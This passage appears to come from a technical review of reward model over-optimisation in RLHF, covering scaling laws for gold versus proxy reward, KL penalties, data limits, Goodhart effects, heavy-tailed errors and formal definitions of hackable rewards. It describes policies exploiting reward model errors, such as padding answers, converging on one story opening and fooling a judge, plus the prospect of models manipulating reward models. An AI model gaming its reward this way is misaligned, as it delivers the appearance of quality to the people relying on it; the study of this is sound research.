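A safe KL divergence for best-of-n is a poor guide to a safe one for training. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve gold reward and to over-optimise. Best-of-n only chooses among the starting policy's own responses, and its divergence grows roughly with log n. Each PPO step starts where the last one ended, and the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of that divergence may be unrelated to reward. For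 example, a policy that came to prefer one synonym over another would move away from the starting policy without its answers getting better or worse.

The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted gold reward against proxy reward. Reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between the two rewards but reached a higher peak gold reward. Beirami and colleagues showed that the distances for best-of-n are only upper bounds.

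To find the peak for a particular system, a developer needs some gold scores. Khalaf and colleagues explain how to find it for best-of-n with one batch of scored responses. The developer samples many responses from the reference policy and ranks them by proxy reward, from u = 0 for the lowest to u = 1 for the highest. The winner among n samples falls at position u with probability density n·uⁿ⁻¹. If g(u) is the gold reward at that position, the mean gold reward for any n is the integral of g(u)·n·uⁿ⁻¹ from 0 to 1. The developer can therefore calculate the whole curve without running best-of-n separately at each n. Khalaf and colleagues suggest taking the gold scores from a judge model or from a reward model too expensive for everyday use. Errors in these scores will affect where the peak appears to be.

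### Larger reward models and more data

With the policy fixed at 1.2 billion parameters, the coefficients changed smoothly as the proxies grew, roughly in line with the logarithm of the proxies' parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single α fitted every size of proxy, and only β fell. By the formula for d*, a lower β moves the peak further out and raises it, so optimisation against a larger reward model can go further and achieve more. Because the coefficients change smoothly, researchers can also predict the peak for a size they have not tried.

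More preference data also helped, though its effect on the coefficients was less regular. Reward models of every size learned very little from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. To check whether they just needed more training steps, Gao and colleagues compared repeated data with new data. A reward model that guesses at random has a loss of log 2, or 0.693. The average loss was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four. One pass through 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655. The new comparisons also substantially improved gold reward after optimisation, while the repeated passes had no effect on it.

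Larger reward models did not pass this threshold noticeably earlier than smaller ones. Gao and colleagues mention that other internal results contradicted this, so the finding may be specific to their set-up.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" (Gao et al., 2022) hypothesises that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons will withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their size and amount of training data, and reports weak evidence for this. If this held in general, developers could choose a reward model by testing it on held-out comparisons, without training any policies.

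*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) gives a reason for doubt. The researchers trained policies to write stories, using judge models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. These judges learned from the verdicts of a 32-billion-parameter judge, which was trained on Reddit votes for stories and served as the gold standard. During training, the policy wrote two new stories for each prompt, the small judge chose one, and the policy learned from the pair by DPO. Some judges wrote out their reasoning before the verdict, while others gave only the verdict.

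The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge on held-out stories more often than the verdict-only judges did at every size. Even so, the verdict-only judges trained the policy with the higher peak gold score in seven of eight matched settings. The same pattern appeared across successive versions of one reasoning judge, where a version with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%.

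This doesn't show that reasoning makes judges worse. The researchers trained the two kinds of judge by different methods, and the gold judge was a verdict-only model from the same family, so it may have rated responses similarly to the verdict-only judges. They also compared accuracy, whereas Gao and colleagues' suggestion was about loss. But choosing the judge with the best test accuracy would usually have produced a policy that the gold judge rated lower.

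A larger judge helped more reliably than one with higher test accuracy. A policy with 4 billion parameters reached a peak gold Elo rating of 1,488 with a verdict-only judge of its own size and 1,719 with one of 14 billion, so it was worth using a judge much larger than the policy. Elo ratings, also used in chess, are calculated from pairwise wins. Size helped less consistently for reasoning judges, and the one with 8 billion parameters slightly outperformed the one with 14 billion.

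### Do larger policies over-optimise sooner?

Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and saw little sign that the larger one found the reward model's weaknesses sooner. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also nearly the same.

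*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), an overview of this research, notes that the finding rests on only two sizes. Raychev and colleagues tested four policy sizes, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, all with 4-billion-parameter judges. With the reasoning judge, the two smallest policies were still near their best when training ended, after about 460 steps. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320, and the largest peaked around step 130, though its peak was the highest. With the verdict-only judge, larger policies simply reached higher gold ratings.

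The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because one measured the peak in nats and the other in training steps. A larger policy might move further with each step and so reach the same peak distance in fewer steps. But in Gao and colleagues' runs, the larger policy moved a shorter distance in the same number of steps, so this explanation works only if the newer policies behave differently. Whatever its cause, the earlier peak matters to a developer who stops after a fixed number of steps.

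### The KL penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues also tested whether the KL penalty produces a better policy or just keeps the policy closer to its starting point. They trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a reward model of the same size, varying the penalty weight λ.

A higher penalty weight λ made the policy settle closer to the reference. But at any given distance, gold reward was about the same as when a run without a penalty reached that distance. The penalty therefore worked like early stopping, in which a developer ends training before performance falls. At a given distance, it raised proxy reward but not gold reward, which widened the gap between them. For this reason, the researchers set the penalty to zero in all their other experiments.

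Gao and colleagues warn that the result may depend heavily on the training settings. PPO also limits how far each update can move the policy from its recent version, which slows the policy's departure from the original reference too. In these experiments, this built-in limit seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty, and Gao and colleagues did not know why. Lambert takes the opposite view of the explicit penalty in his textbook, writing that a higher one reduces over-optimisation at a given KL distance.

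Later experiments mostly support the comparison with early stopping. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) repeated the set-up with open models, using a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model, and proxies trained on data in which a quarter of the labels were wrong. Gold reward again rose and then fell. With a single reward model and PPO, preventing the fall required a λ of 0.2, which considerably reduced the policy's final performance. We would expect this if a strong penalty stops the policy before it reaches its best performance.

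Raychev and colleagues varied the penalty strength λ between 0.1 and 0.002 in DPO training. The peak gold rating rose from 357 with the strongest penalty to 1,122 with the weakest, although it did not rise at every step in between. Over this range, a strong penalty mainly kept the policy from improving.

Over-optimisation cannot depend only on distance from the reference policy. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) compared penalties of several strengths with a method that keeps the policy to the kinds of response the reward model learned from. With the penalties, gold reward rose consistently only near the reference. The other method avoided over-optimisation at greater distances, which suggests that the harm comes from leaving the region where the reward model is reliable. KL divergence is only a rough measure of whether the policy has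 left that region.

The route the policy takes can also matter. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared two ways of training in stages. One periodically replaced the reference with the current policy and kept the penalty weight λ the same. The other kept the original reference and divided λ by two in the second stage, by three in the third, and so on. In theory, both lead to the same optimal policy if every stage runs to completion, but replacing the reference worked better in practice. The researchers think this is because the penalty then keeps the policy near the good region it has just found, whereas a weaker penalty around the old reference does not.

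Some large training runs now set the penalty to zero. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes training models of 8 and 14 billion parameters this way for about 800 steps, against a reward model of 72 billion. The reasoning versions of the two models gained 18 and 19 points on ArenaHard, where a judge model assesses answers to difficult prompts, but lost 21 and 12 points on IFEval, which checks whether answers obey exact instructions such as a word limit.

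The researchers attribute the second result mainly to an overlap between the training prompts and IFEval's prompts, and add that the qualities people prefer can conflict with strict instructions. The run was successful as judged by ArenaHard, but a developer who cared mainly about following instructions exactly would have called it over-optimised. A later stage of training, which directly rewarded the models for following such instructions, more than restored the lost points.

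*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives a more basic reason not to rely on the penalty. A policy that stays close to the reference still maximises the wrong reward, only over a smaller range of policies.

### How data limits the gain

In Gao and colleagues' formulas, the amount of preference data has no term of its own and acts only through α and β. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (September 2026) derived a law that includes it. If a developer has M comparisons and allows the policy to move K nats from the reference, the attainable gain in gold reward grows in proportion to

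√min(log M, K).

The smaller of log M and K sets the limit. The proof uses an idealised problem in which every response has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The developer knows about these rewards only from the results of the M comparisons.

The first half of the proof shows that no policy can exceed the gain given by the law. For any t > 0, a policy within K nats of the reference can gain at most K/t + tσ²/2. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). Intuitively, a policy within K nats can pick out about one response in eᴷ, and the best of eᴷ normal draws is about σ√(2K) above average.

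The amount of data also limits the possible gain. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the developer has no reason to expect any other response to be better than average. Even with unlimited divergence, the policy can therefore do no better than the best of 2M draws, about σ√(2 log 2M) above average.

The second half gives a method that achieves this growth rate. The developer takes about √(2M) responses and compares every pair, which uses up the M comparisons and gives a complete ranking. To answer, the system draws eᴷ of these responses at random, or all of them if there are fewer, and returns the highest-ranked. This uses at most K nats. Ranking √(2M) responses rather than 2M halves the logarithm, which changes the constant but not how the gain grows. If the labels are noisy, the developer can rank responses by how often they win, and the same growth rate holds with a constant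 that depends on the noise.

More data therefore bring sharply diminishing returns. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, from 6.9 to 13.8, which multiplies the attainable gain by only √2, or about 1.41. In practice, K should grow in proportion to log M, since extra optimisation gains nothing once the data are the limit, and a policy held too close to the reference can't use extra data.

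Nothing in this idealised problem makes gold reward fall, because the proof uses a proxy that gives each response its expected gold reward given the data. That proxy is right on average however hard the policy optimises against it. Real reward models systematically overrate some responses, so the law describes the best result a developer can hope for. Gao and colleagues' curves are still needed to describe what happens when optimisation goes on too long.

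### Testing the data law

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They took 1,000 prompts that people had entered on LMArena, a website for comparing chatbots, and sampled 600 responses to each from a small open model. They paired the responses to get 300 comparisons per prompt, or 300,000 in total, and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these, adding prompts to increase the number. They then ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts, up to n = 8,192, and recorded the highest gold reward reached with each proxy.

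For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. Across all three proxy sizes, the √log M line explained between 97.0% and 99.2% of the variation with noiseless labels. It explained between 94.7% and 96.3% when labels were drawn at random from the Bradley–Terry model, which made a third of them differ from the noiseless ones.

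But a straight line in log M did almost as well. For the smallest proxy, it explained 99.0% with noiseless labels and, with noisy labels, 95.4% against the square root's 95.1%. The tests showed no clear difference between the two for that proxy. They favoured the square root for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels, though the differences were small.

This is unsurprising, because log M only rises from 6.4 to 12.6 between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and a square root is almost straight over so short a range. The choice would matter more for a much larger dataset. If both lines pass through the same endpoints, a thousand times more data adds 85% of the gain seen so far under the square root and 111% under the plain logarithm. The experiment is good evidence that returns diminish sharply, but weaker evidence for the exact formula.

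The experiment is also a better test of the formula than of the theory behind it, because its conditions differed from those the theory assumes. In the idealised problem, a comparison gives no information about any response outside the pair. In the experiment, every test response answered a new prompt, so the proxies could succeed only by generalising from other prompts. The gold rewards were also not quite normally distributed. The same curve still appeared, which suggests the formula may hold more widely than the proof does, though perhaps for other reasons.

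The smooth fit from 600 comparisons upwards also suggests that Gao and colleagues' threshold of about 2,000 is not a general minimum. The newer proxies started from more recent language models, which may need fewer examples to learn the preferences in the labels.

Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n and the exact solution of the KL-regularised objective, but did not train a policy. For the exact solution, they reweighted the 8,192 sampled responses, which shows what ideal optimisation would choose from those samples. A policy in training can learn to write responses that its starting version would almost never produce, and may find errors that no sample of 8,192 contains.

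### When the gold score is wrong too

Both groups used a reward model in place of people. Stiennon and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall in human ratings, so the pattern isn't just a product of using one model to grade another. The coefficients may still depend on this substitution, because a proxy and a gold model are both neural networks trained on similar text and may make some of the same mistakes. If they share a mistake, a policy can exploit it without lowering the gold reward, and the curve will make optimisation look safer than it is. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up also misses any difference between what labellers choose and what they want.

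In one example, the policy was asked what is full of holes but still holds water, and a proxy of 12 million parameters selected the best answers. The best of 10 was "A sponge", with a gold reward of 0.48. The best of 100 described a tornado. Its proxy score was much higher but its gold reward was −0.34, the pattern expected from over-optimisation. The best of 30,000 was about potholes, and its gold reward was 0.55, higher than the sponge's. On this question, moving from the right answer to a wrong one therefore counts as an improvement in the experiment.

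A single question is weak evidence, and the averages over many prompts are much smoother. But you can't tell from a rising average what the policy wrote. Raychev and colleagues looked at the stories from one of their verdict-only runs at its gold peak and found that 94% began with the same line.

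## Why does the true goal fall instead of merely lagging behind?

The curves that Gao and colleagues fitted describe the fall in gold reward but do not explain it. If a reward model's errors were purely random, gold reward would rise more slowly than proxy reward, but it would keep rising. The fall must therefore depend on how large the errors can get and which responses they favour.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

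*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimisation can break the link between a proxy and a goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Answer length illustrates the first three. Suppose longer answers in the preference data tend to be better, and the reward model has learned to score them higher.

The *regressional* effect arises because length is only a rough guide to quality. Some of the highest-scoring answers are excellent and others are merely long, so on average they are good, but not as good as their scores suggest. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable because selecting on any inexact measure also selects for its errors.

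The *extremal* effect arises when optimisation produces answers unlike those in the data. Longer answers may be better in the data, which might run from 50 words to 500, but an answer of 5,000 words may still be worse than either. Gao and colleagues had seen policies in other experiments write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two versions of the effect. In the first, a single relationship holds everywhere but the learned version is too simple, as when a straight line fits only the first part of a curve. In the second, the relationship itself changes, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than its makers planned for.

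The *causal* effect of length on quality depends on why the two go together. If informative answers are better and also need more words, adding words to an answer makes it longer but no more informative. The optimisation method may then matter, because best-of-n picks the longest of several ordinary answers, which probably is more informative, whereas training can teach a policy to pad.

The *adversarial* effect involves another agent with its own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant cite a possibly untrue story that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the reward. Gao and colleagues thought the models in their 2022 experiments were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that their curves might not hold for models that could.

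*Embedded Agency* (2019) likens the regressional effect to interpolation and the extremal effect to extrapolation. Anyone who knows how noisy a score is can correct for the regressional effect by discounting high values. The extremal effect is harder to anticipate, because data from the ordinary range may not show where the score will stop tracking the goal.

### Noise slows the rise but cannot reverse it

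The regressional case is simple enough to work out in full. Let G be the gold reward and Z the noise, independent of each other and both normal with mean zero, and let the proxy be M = G + Z. For any number k, the gold reward splits into two parts:

G = kM + (G − kM).

Because the noise is independent of the gold reward, the covariance of G and M is just Var(G). The covariance of the second part with M is therefore Var(G) − k[Var(G) + Var(Z)], which is zero when

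k = Var(G) / [Var(G) + Var(Z)].

Jointly normal variables that are uncorrelated are also independent, so with this k the second part averages zero at every proxy score. The expected gold reward at a proxy score of m is therefore km. If the two variances are equal, k is one half, so responses with a proxy score of 4 have an average gold reward of 2, and those with a proxy score of 8 have an average of 4. The gap between proxy score and gold reward widens as the proxy score rises, but the average gold reward keeps rising too.

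The same holds for a policy trained with a KL penalty. The optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by e^(M/λ), which raises mean gold reward by Var(G)/λ and mean noise by Var(Z)/λ. Its KL divergence is [Var(G) + Var(Z)]/(2λ²). If both variances are 1, the distance d is 1/λ, and both rewards rise linearly with it, with mean gold reward equal to d and mean proxy reward equal to 2d. Half of the divergence comes from noise.

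This holds even if gold rewards aren't normally distributed. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives the slope for any bounded distribution of gold reward G when the noise is independent and normal with standard deviation σ. At proxy reward M = m, expected gold reward rises by Var(G | M = m)/σ² per unit of proxy reward. Because variance is never negative, such noise can shrink the gain almost to nothing but can't turn it into a loss. Gao and colleagues did see gold reward fall, so they concluded that either the noise violated these assumptions or another kind of Goodhart effect was involved.

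A reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons does not fully determine how badly it over-optimises, which is a second reason to doubt that noise is the only cause. If it were, the normal model would apply, and the proxy would order a random pair correctly with probability 1/2 + arcsin(√k)/π. This is 75% when k is one half, so any two reward models with 75% accuracy would have the same k. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, derived a relationship between accuracy and over-optimisation from the same assumptions and compared it with experiments. They trained ten versions of an 8-billion-parameter reward model, reversing a different share of the labels for each, and used each version in turn as the gold standard for the other nine. More accurate reward models tended to produce better policies, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for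 PPO, but models with similar accuracy over-optimised to quite different degrees.

### What α and β may measure

Gao and colleagues link α, the initial rise in their formulas, and β, the downward bend, to different kinds of error. Proxy reward rises roughly linearly with d. If noise were the only error, gold reward would also be linear in d, but with a lower slope. They therefore attribute the gap between the proxy's slope and α to noise. In the example with equal variances, the proxy's slope is 2, α is 1 and β is zero.

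"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes most of β to the extremal effect, which arises as the policy's text becomes less like the reward model's training data. If so, β falls as reward models grow because larger ones score unfamiliar text more accurately.

The formula for reinforcement learning also gives a rough idea of how much fresh labels could help. Suppose a developer covers the distance d in k equal stages and trains a new reward model for each, with the same α and β. If the distances add up, the final gold reward is higher by βd log k than with a single reward model. The loss due to noise remains, because each new reward model is as noisy as the last.

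This reading is plausible, but Gao and colleagues did not measure the two kinds of error separately. Since a straight line fits the proxy scores only roughly, the slope they compare with α is uncertain. They also expect the causal effect to look much like noise in these curves. If it does, the difference between the slopes would include the effect of padding as well as random error.

### When a few errors are enormous

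Normally distributed noise almost never produces a very large error. Some other distributions do so much more often, which changes how a high score should be interpreted. A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential, meaning that e^(tx) · P(Z > x) grows without limit for every t > 0. Otherwise, the tail is light.

The table compares a response with a gold reward of 3 to one with a gold reward of 0, under three distributions of an independent error. Each entry is the probability that the better response scores above the threshold, divided by the same probability for the worse response.

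| Distribution of the error | Score above 5 | Score above 10 | Score above 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 79,000 | 170 billion | about 10¹²⁸ |
| Exponential, P(Z > t) = e^(−t) | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Power law, P(Z > t) = 1/t² | 6.3 | 2.0 | 1.06 |

If the errors are normally distributed, the higher the score, the stronger the evidence that the response is good. If they are exponential, a high score is still evidence of quality, but beyond a certain point the evidence stops getting stronger. If they follow a power law, which has a heavy tail, a score above 100 is almost no evidence of quality, because an enormous error is by far the most likely cause however good or bad the response is.

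Gui and colleagues proved the corresponding results for best-of-n when gold reward is bounded and errors are independent. As n grows, gold reward approaches its maximum under normal errors and levels off under errors with exponential tails. Under heavy-tailed errors, it rises but eventually falls back to the reference policy's average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found the same pattern for a power-law error, and showed that the fall can begin early. By their rule of thumb, even a proxy that has a 0.99 correlation with the goal is unsafe for selecting more narrowly than the top 14% of options, which is about how narrowly best-of-7 selects.

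Heavy tails can therefore make gold reward peak and then fall. If the errors are independent of quality, though, gold reward falls only to its starting level, because the responses that optimisation selects are no better or worse than random ones.

### Why a KL penalty may not help

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that a penalty for moving away from the reference policy can fail completely as a safeguard against rare, enormous errors. Suppose that the reference policy's proxy rewards have a heavy tail and a finite mean. Then for any target mean proxy reward and any divergence limit above zero, some policy exceeds the target while staying within the limit. If gold reward has a light tail, the mean gold reward of such policies approaches a value no higher than the reference policy's as the divergence limit shrinks to zero.

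An example shows how little divergence this takes. Suppose that the error is independent of gold reward and that its chance of exceeding t is 1/t². A policy behaves exactly like the reference, except that one in every 1,000 of its responses has an error above 1,000,000. The reference produces such a response once in a trillion. These responses add at least 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 to the mean proxy reward. They add 0.001 × log(0.001/10⁻¹²) = 0.021 nats to the KL divergence, and the slightly lower probability of all other responses subtracts 0.001, for a total of about 0.02 nats. Because the error is independent of gold reward, the policy's mean gold reward is the same as the reference's.

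To cancel a gain of 1,000, λ would have to be about 50,000. Even that would not be enough against a more extreme policy. If one in every million of its responses has an error above a billion, the policy gains at least 1,000 while diverging by less than 0.00003 nats. If the errors were instead normal with standard deviation 1, raising the mean error by 1,000 would take 500,000 nats.

The theorem for light tails is more encouraging. If gold reward G and error Z are independent, both have light tails and G has no upper limit, the optimal policy's mean gold reward grows without limit as λ approaches zero. The weight e^(M/λ) splits into e^(G/λ) and e^(Z/λ), and because G and Z are independent, the second factor cancels out of the average of G. At any λ, the policy therefore achieves the same mean gold reward as it would with a perfect proxy, though it moves further from the reference. This works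 only if the average of e^(Z/λ) is finite. Under a heavy-tailed error it is infinite for every λ, so the objective has no best policy.

The result for heavy tails shows that harmful policies exist near the reference, but not that training will find them. PPO learns only from responses it samples, and it will almost certainly never sample a response that appears once in a trillion. Kwa and colleagues agree that the outcome depends on how training proceeds. They also point out that a reward with an upper limit avoids the problem. But a limit has a drawback when the true stakes are heavy-tailed. An agent that trades shares, for example, would have no incentive to seek gains or avoid losses beyond the limit.

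### The tails of two real reward models

Kwa and colleagues then checked whether real reward models have heavy tails, using a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha. They had a chat model write 16,000 short texts and scored them with Starling. The scores looked roughly normal, suggesting a light tail. They also scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with both models. Pythia's scores looked roughly normal too, but Starling's were harder to interpret, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. The researchers gave more weight to the results from the chat model's texts because a real policy starts from sensible text.

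Sampling rarely reaches the extremes, so the researchers also used a search algorithm that alters tokens to push Starling's score as high as possible. The best string it found scored only a few points above the average, and the chat model would almost never write it. A policy that used this string for 1% of its responses would diverge from the chat model by about 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 in mean reward. In the power-law example, a policy gains far more reward per nat of divergence.

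These results are consistent with light tails but cannot establish them. A sample of 16,000 provides little information about responses that appear once in a million, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts. Gui and colleagues proved that no finite sample can rule out a later fall. In one of their simulations, the error had a heavy tail that shrank quickly (a Student's t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom). Gold reward was still rising at n = 512, although in theory it must eventually return to its starting value. Kwa and colleagues also measured the proxy reward, not the error. Both gold reward and error could have heavy tails that cancel in the sum, though they think this unlikely.

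The measurements don't explain why Gao and colleagues saw gold reward fall, since the theorem implies that optimisation keeps helping if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues mention that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier-tailed errors than the open ones they tested, but they favour the explanation that errors are not independent of quality, so that responses with large errors tend to be bad.

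### Errors that favour bad answers

In the toy example with three responses, the proxy's only error is to overrate the worst one, the empty phrase, and that is enough to make gold reward fall. Heavy tails aren't involved, because no score is above 3. They weren't involved with the judge that accepted "Thought Process:" as a correct answer either, because its reward was always 0 or 1, so no error could exceed 1.

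Errors can depend on quality even if they average zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which gold reward is normal with standard deviation 1. Mediocre responses, with gold reward between −1 and 1, receive normal errors with standard deviation 2, and all others receive none. The proxy is unbiased, and both gold reward and error have light tails. A response outside the mediocre range can score above 5 only if its gold reward is above 5, which happens about three times in ten million. Mediocre responses with large positive errors score above 5 more than ten thousand times as often, so strong selection on the proxy returns mediocre responses. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of expected gold reward as zero, but it is 1, because the best of the mediocre responses need the smallest errors to reach a high score. If the errors were normal but independent of gold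 reward, expected gold reward would grow without limit.

If the errors are largest on bad responses, selection ends up worse than choosing at random. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyse questions with right and wrong answers, where the scores of each group follow a normal distribution. Suppose that half of the answers are right. Right answers have a mean score of 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers have a lower mean, 0, but a wider spread of 1.5. The chance that an answer is right then depends on its score as follows:

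| Score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the answer is right | 48% | 65% | 69% | 60% | 37% | 12% | 2% |

A higher score means an answer is more likely to be right, but only up to a score of about 2. Beyond that, it means the answer is less likely to be right, because right answers almost never score so high and wrong ones occasionally do. As n grows, best-of-n therefore improves until the answers it selects start to score above about 2, and then it gets worse.

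Yano and colleagues estimate the number of samples at which the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one:

n* = exp[(μ_right − μ_wrong)² / (2(σ_wrong − σ_right)²)],

where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation of each group's scores. For the values in the table, n* is about 7. If the wrong answers' spread is 1.2 instead of 1.5, it rises to about 270,000. The formula is a first-order approximation that puts the crossing too early, but it shows how a small change in the errors can decide whether anyone ever sees the fall.

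Gui and colleagues simulated best-of-n selection using a proxy whose errors were normally distributed and larger for worse responses. In four of six settings, the true reward had clearly fallen by n = 512. In the worst setting, best-of-n ended up doing worse than choosing a response at random. In one of the settings where the true reward fell, the proxy still ordered 83% of pairs correctly.

Not every dependence between error and quality produces a rise and then a fall. For errors that are jointly normal with gold reward, Majka and El-Mhamdi found that expected gold reward grows in proportion to the proxy, with slope

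[Var(G) + Cov(G, Z)] / Var(M).

The slope is positive under the assumption that gold reward varies more than the error. Without that assumption, a strongly negative covariance between the two could make the slope negative, but gold reward would then fall from the start. For gold reward to rise and then fall, the dependence between them must be less regular.

The outcome can be even worse when the error depends on gold reward and has heavy tails. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the error has the same mean and variance at every level of gold reward, so checking either would not reveal the problem. Only the thickness of the tail differs, and the worst options have the thickest tails. As selection becomes stricter, expected gold reward falls without limit.

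How far gold reward falls depends on what the proxy ranks highest. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) consider gold rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a proxy that assigns the same scores to responses in a different order. The optimal policy weights a response with proxy score u by e^(u/λ), so mistakes near the top matter far more than mistakes near the bottom. As λ shrinks to zero, mean gold reward approaches that of the top-ranked response. By their formula, if the proxy reverses the order of the best tenth of responses, mean gold reward peaks at about 0.93 and then falls to 0.90. If it reverses the best half, mean gold reward returns to its starting value of 0.5. It ends below 0.5 only if the proxy gives its highest scores to responses that are worse than average.

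It is not settled why a reward model's errors would depend on the quality of the text. Gao and colleagues' extremal effect is one plausible explanation. A reward model is likely to make its largest errors on text unlike its training data, and most such text is probably bad, since there are many more ways to write a useless answer than a good one. The largest errors would then fall mostly on bad text, making error and quality statistically dependent.

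Gui and colleagues looked for this pattern in public data, with 13 reward models, five kinds of task and 32 responses to each prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top eighth of responses by score were not worse than average. The other six were all on programming tasks. With Eurus-RM-7B, correctness peaked at n = 2 and fell 5.9 percentage points by n = 32. Three other reward models lowered correctness from the first extra sample, including a 7-billion-parameter Starling model, which lowered it by 16.5 points. Kwa and colleagues had found no clear sign of heavy tails in a Starling model of the same size. The tasks were different, but the comparison fits the view that light tails don't prevent the decline when errors favour wrong answers. The problem could still appear in the other 59 combinations at larger n, because the study stopped at n = 32.

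Gui and colleagues found that the shape of the scores did not usefully predict which combinations would benefit from a limit on n. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the spread of the highest scores reached only 0.36. The correctness of the highest-scoring responses in a separate sample reached 0.98, and ordinary accuracy at ranking responses reached 0.97. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) does get better results by using the shape of each prompt's scores to adjust how cautiously a system selects responses. But it uses "heavy-tailed" in a different sense, for prompts where many responses score close to the maximum, and the scores alone cannot show whether those responses are as good as they are rated.

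## Does every imperfect objective contain a shortcut, and do more capable models make it worse?

A reward model with fewer errors should give a policy fewer ways to go wrong, so developers might hope to build an imperfect proxy that is still safe to optimise. Almost no imperfect proxy meets the strictest definition of safety, but a proxy can fail that definition without ever doing harm.

### Proxies that can never mislead

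Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′),

where J is a policy's average reward. If no such pair exists, the proxy is *unhackable*, and raising its average can never lower the average true reward.

One of their examples is a robot that chooses which rooms to clean among an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each room cleaned. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because cleaning one more of those rooms adds 1 to the true reward and skipping the kitchen loses at most 1. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms.

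The two-room proxy is unhackable only if the robot always cleans the same rooms. If the robot can also choose at random, the proxy can rank a worse policy higher. For example, cleaning only the attic every time earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1. Cleaning both the attic and the kitchen 90% of the time, and neither room otherwise, earns a proxy reward of 0.9 and a true reward of 1.8.

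Language models choose their answers at random, so these mixtures are the normal case for them. Skalse and colleagues proved that over all such policies, an unhackable proxy must either give every policy the same score or rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. The argument is short if a policy can pick one of two other policies at random and stick with it. Suppose a proxy is unhackable and neither reward is constant. Some policy is then best under both rewards, and another is worst under both. Let M_p be the mixture that follows the best policy with probability p and the worst one otherwise. Both of its average rewards rise steadily with p, so any policy π matches M_a on true reward and M_b on proxy reward, for some a and b. If a is smaller than b, a mixture with p halfway between them beats π on true reward and loses to it on proxy reward, which makes the proxy hackable. The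 same happens in reverse if a is larger, so a must equal b for every policy, and the two rewards rank all policies the same way.

For a model that gives single answers, this puts each answer the same fraction of the way from worst to best under both rewards. The proxy must therefore be the gold reward multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant. Wahi's harmless proxy, which only adds a constant, is nearly the only kind possible.

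### Why a hackable proxy may do no harm

Suppose the gold rewards of A, B and C are 1, 0 and −1, as before, but a better proxy scores them 1, 0.8 and 0. This proxy ranks the three responses perfectly but is still hackable. Switching from a policy that gives A 70% of the time and C 30% of the time to one that always gives B raises the mean proxy reward from 0.7 to 0.8 but lowers the mean gold reward from 0.4 to 0.

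Optimising this proxy never lowers gold reward. As the penalty weight λ falls, the optimal policy's mean gold reward changes at the rate

dE[gold]/d(1/λ) = Cov(proxy, gold),

where the covariance is over the responses of the optimal policy at that λ. A proxy that ranks responses correctly never has a negative covariance with gold reward, so gold reward climbs all the way to 1. Hackability requires only that two wrongly ordered policies exist somewhere. Training may never move from the better one to the worse one.

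Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a proxy as hackable even if its only error is too low a score for some excellent behaviour that training would never find, such as a dishwashing robot solving climate change. They also write that a hackable proxy is far from guaranteed to be hacked.

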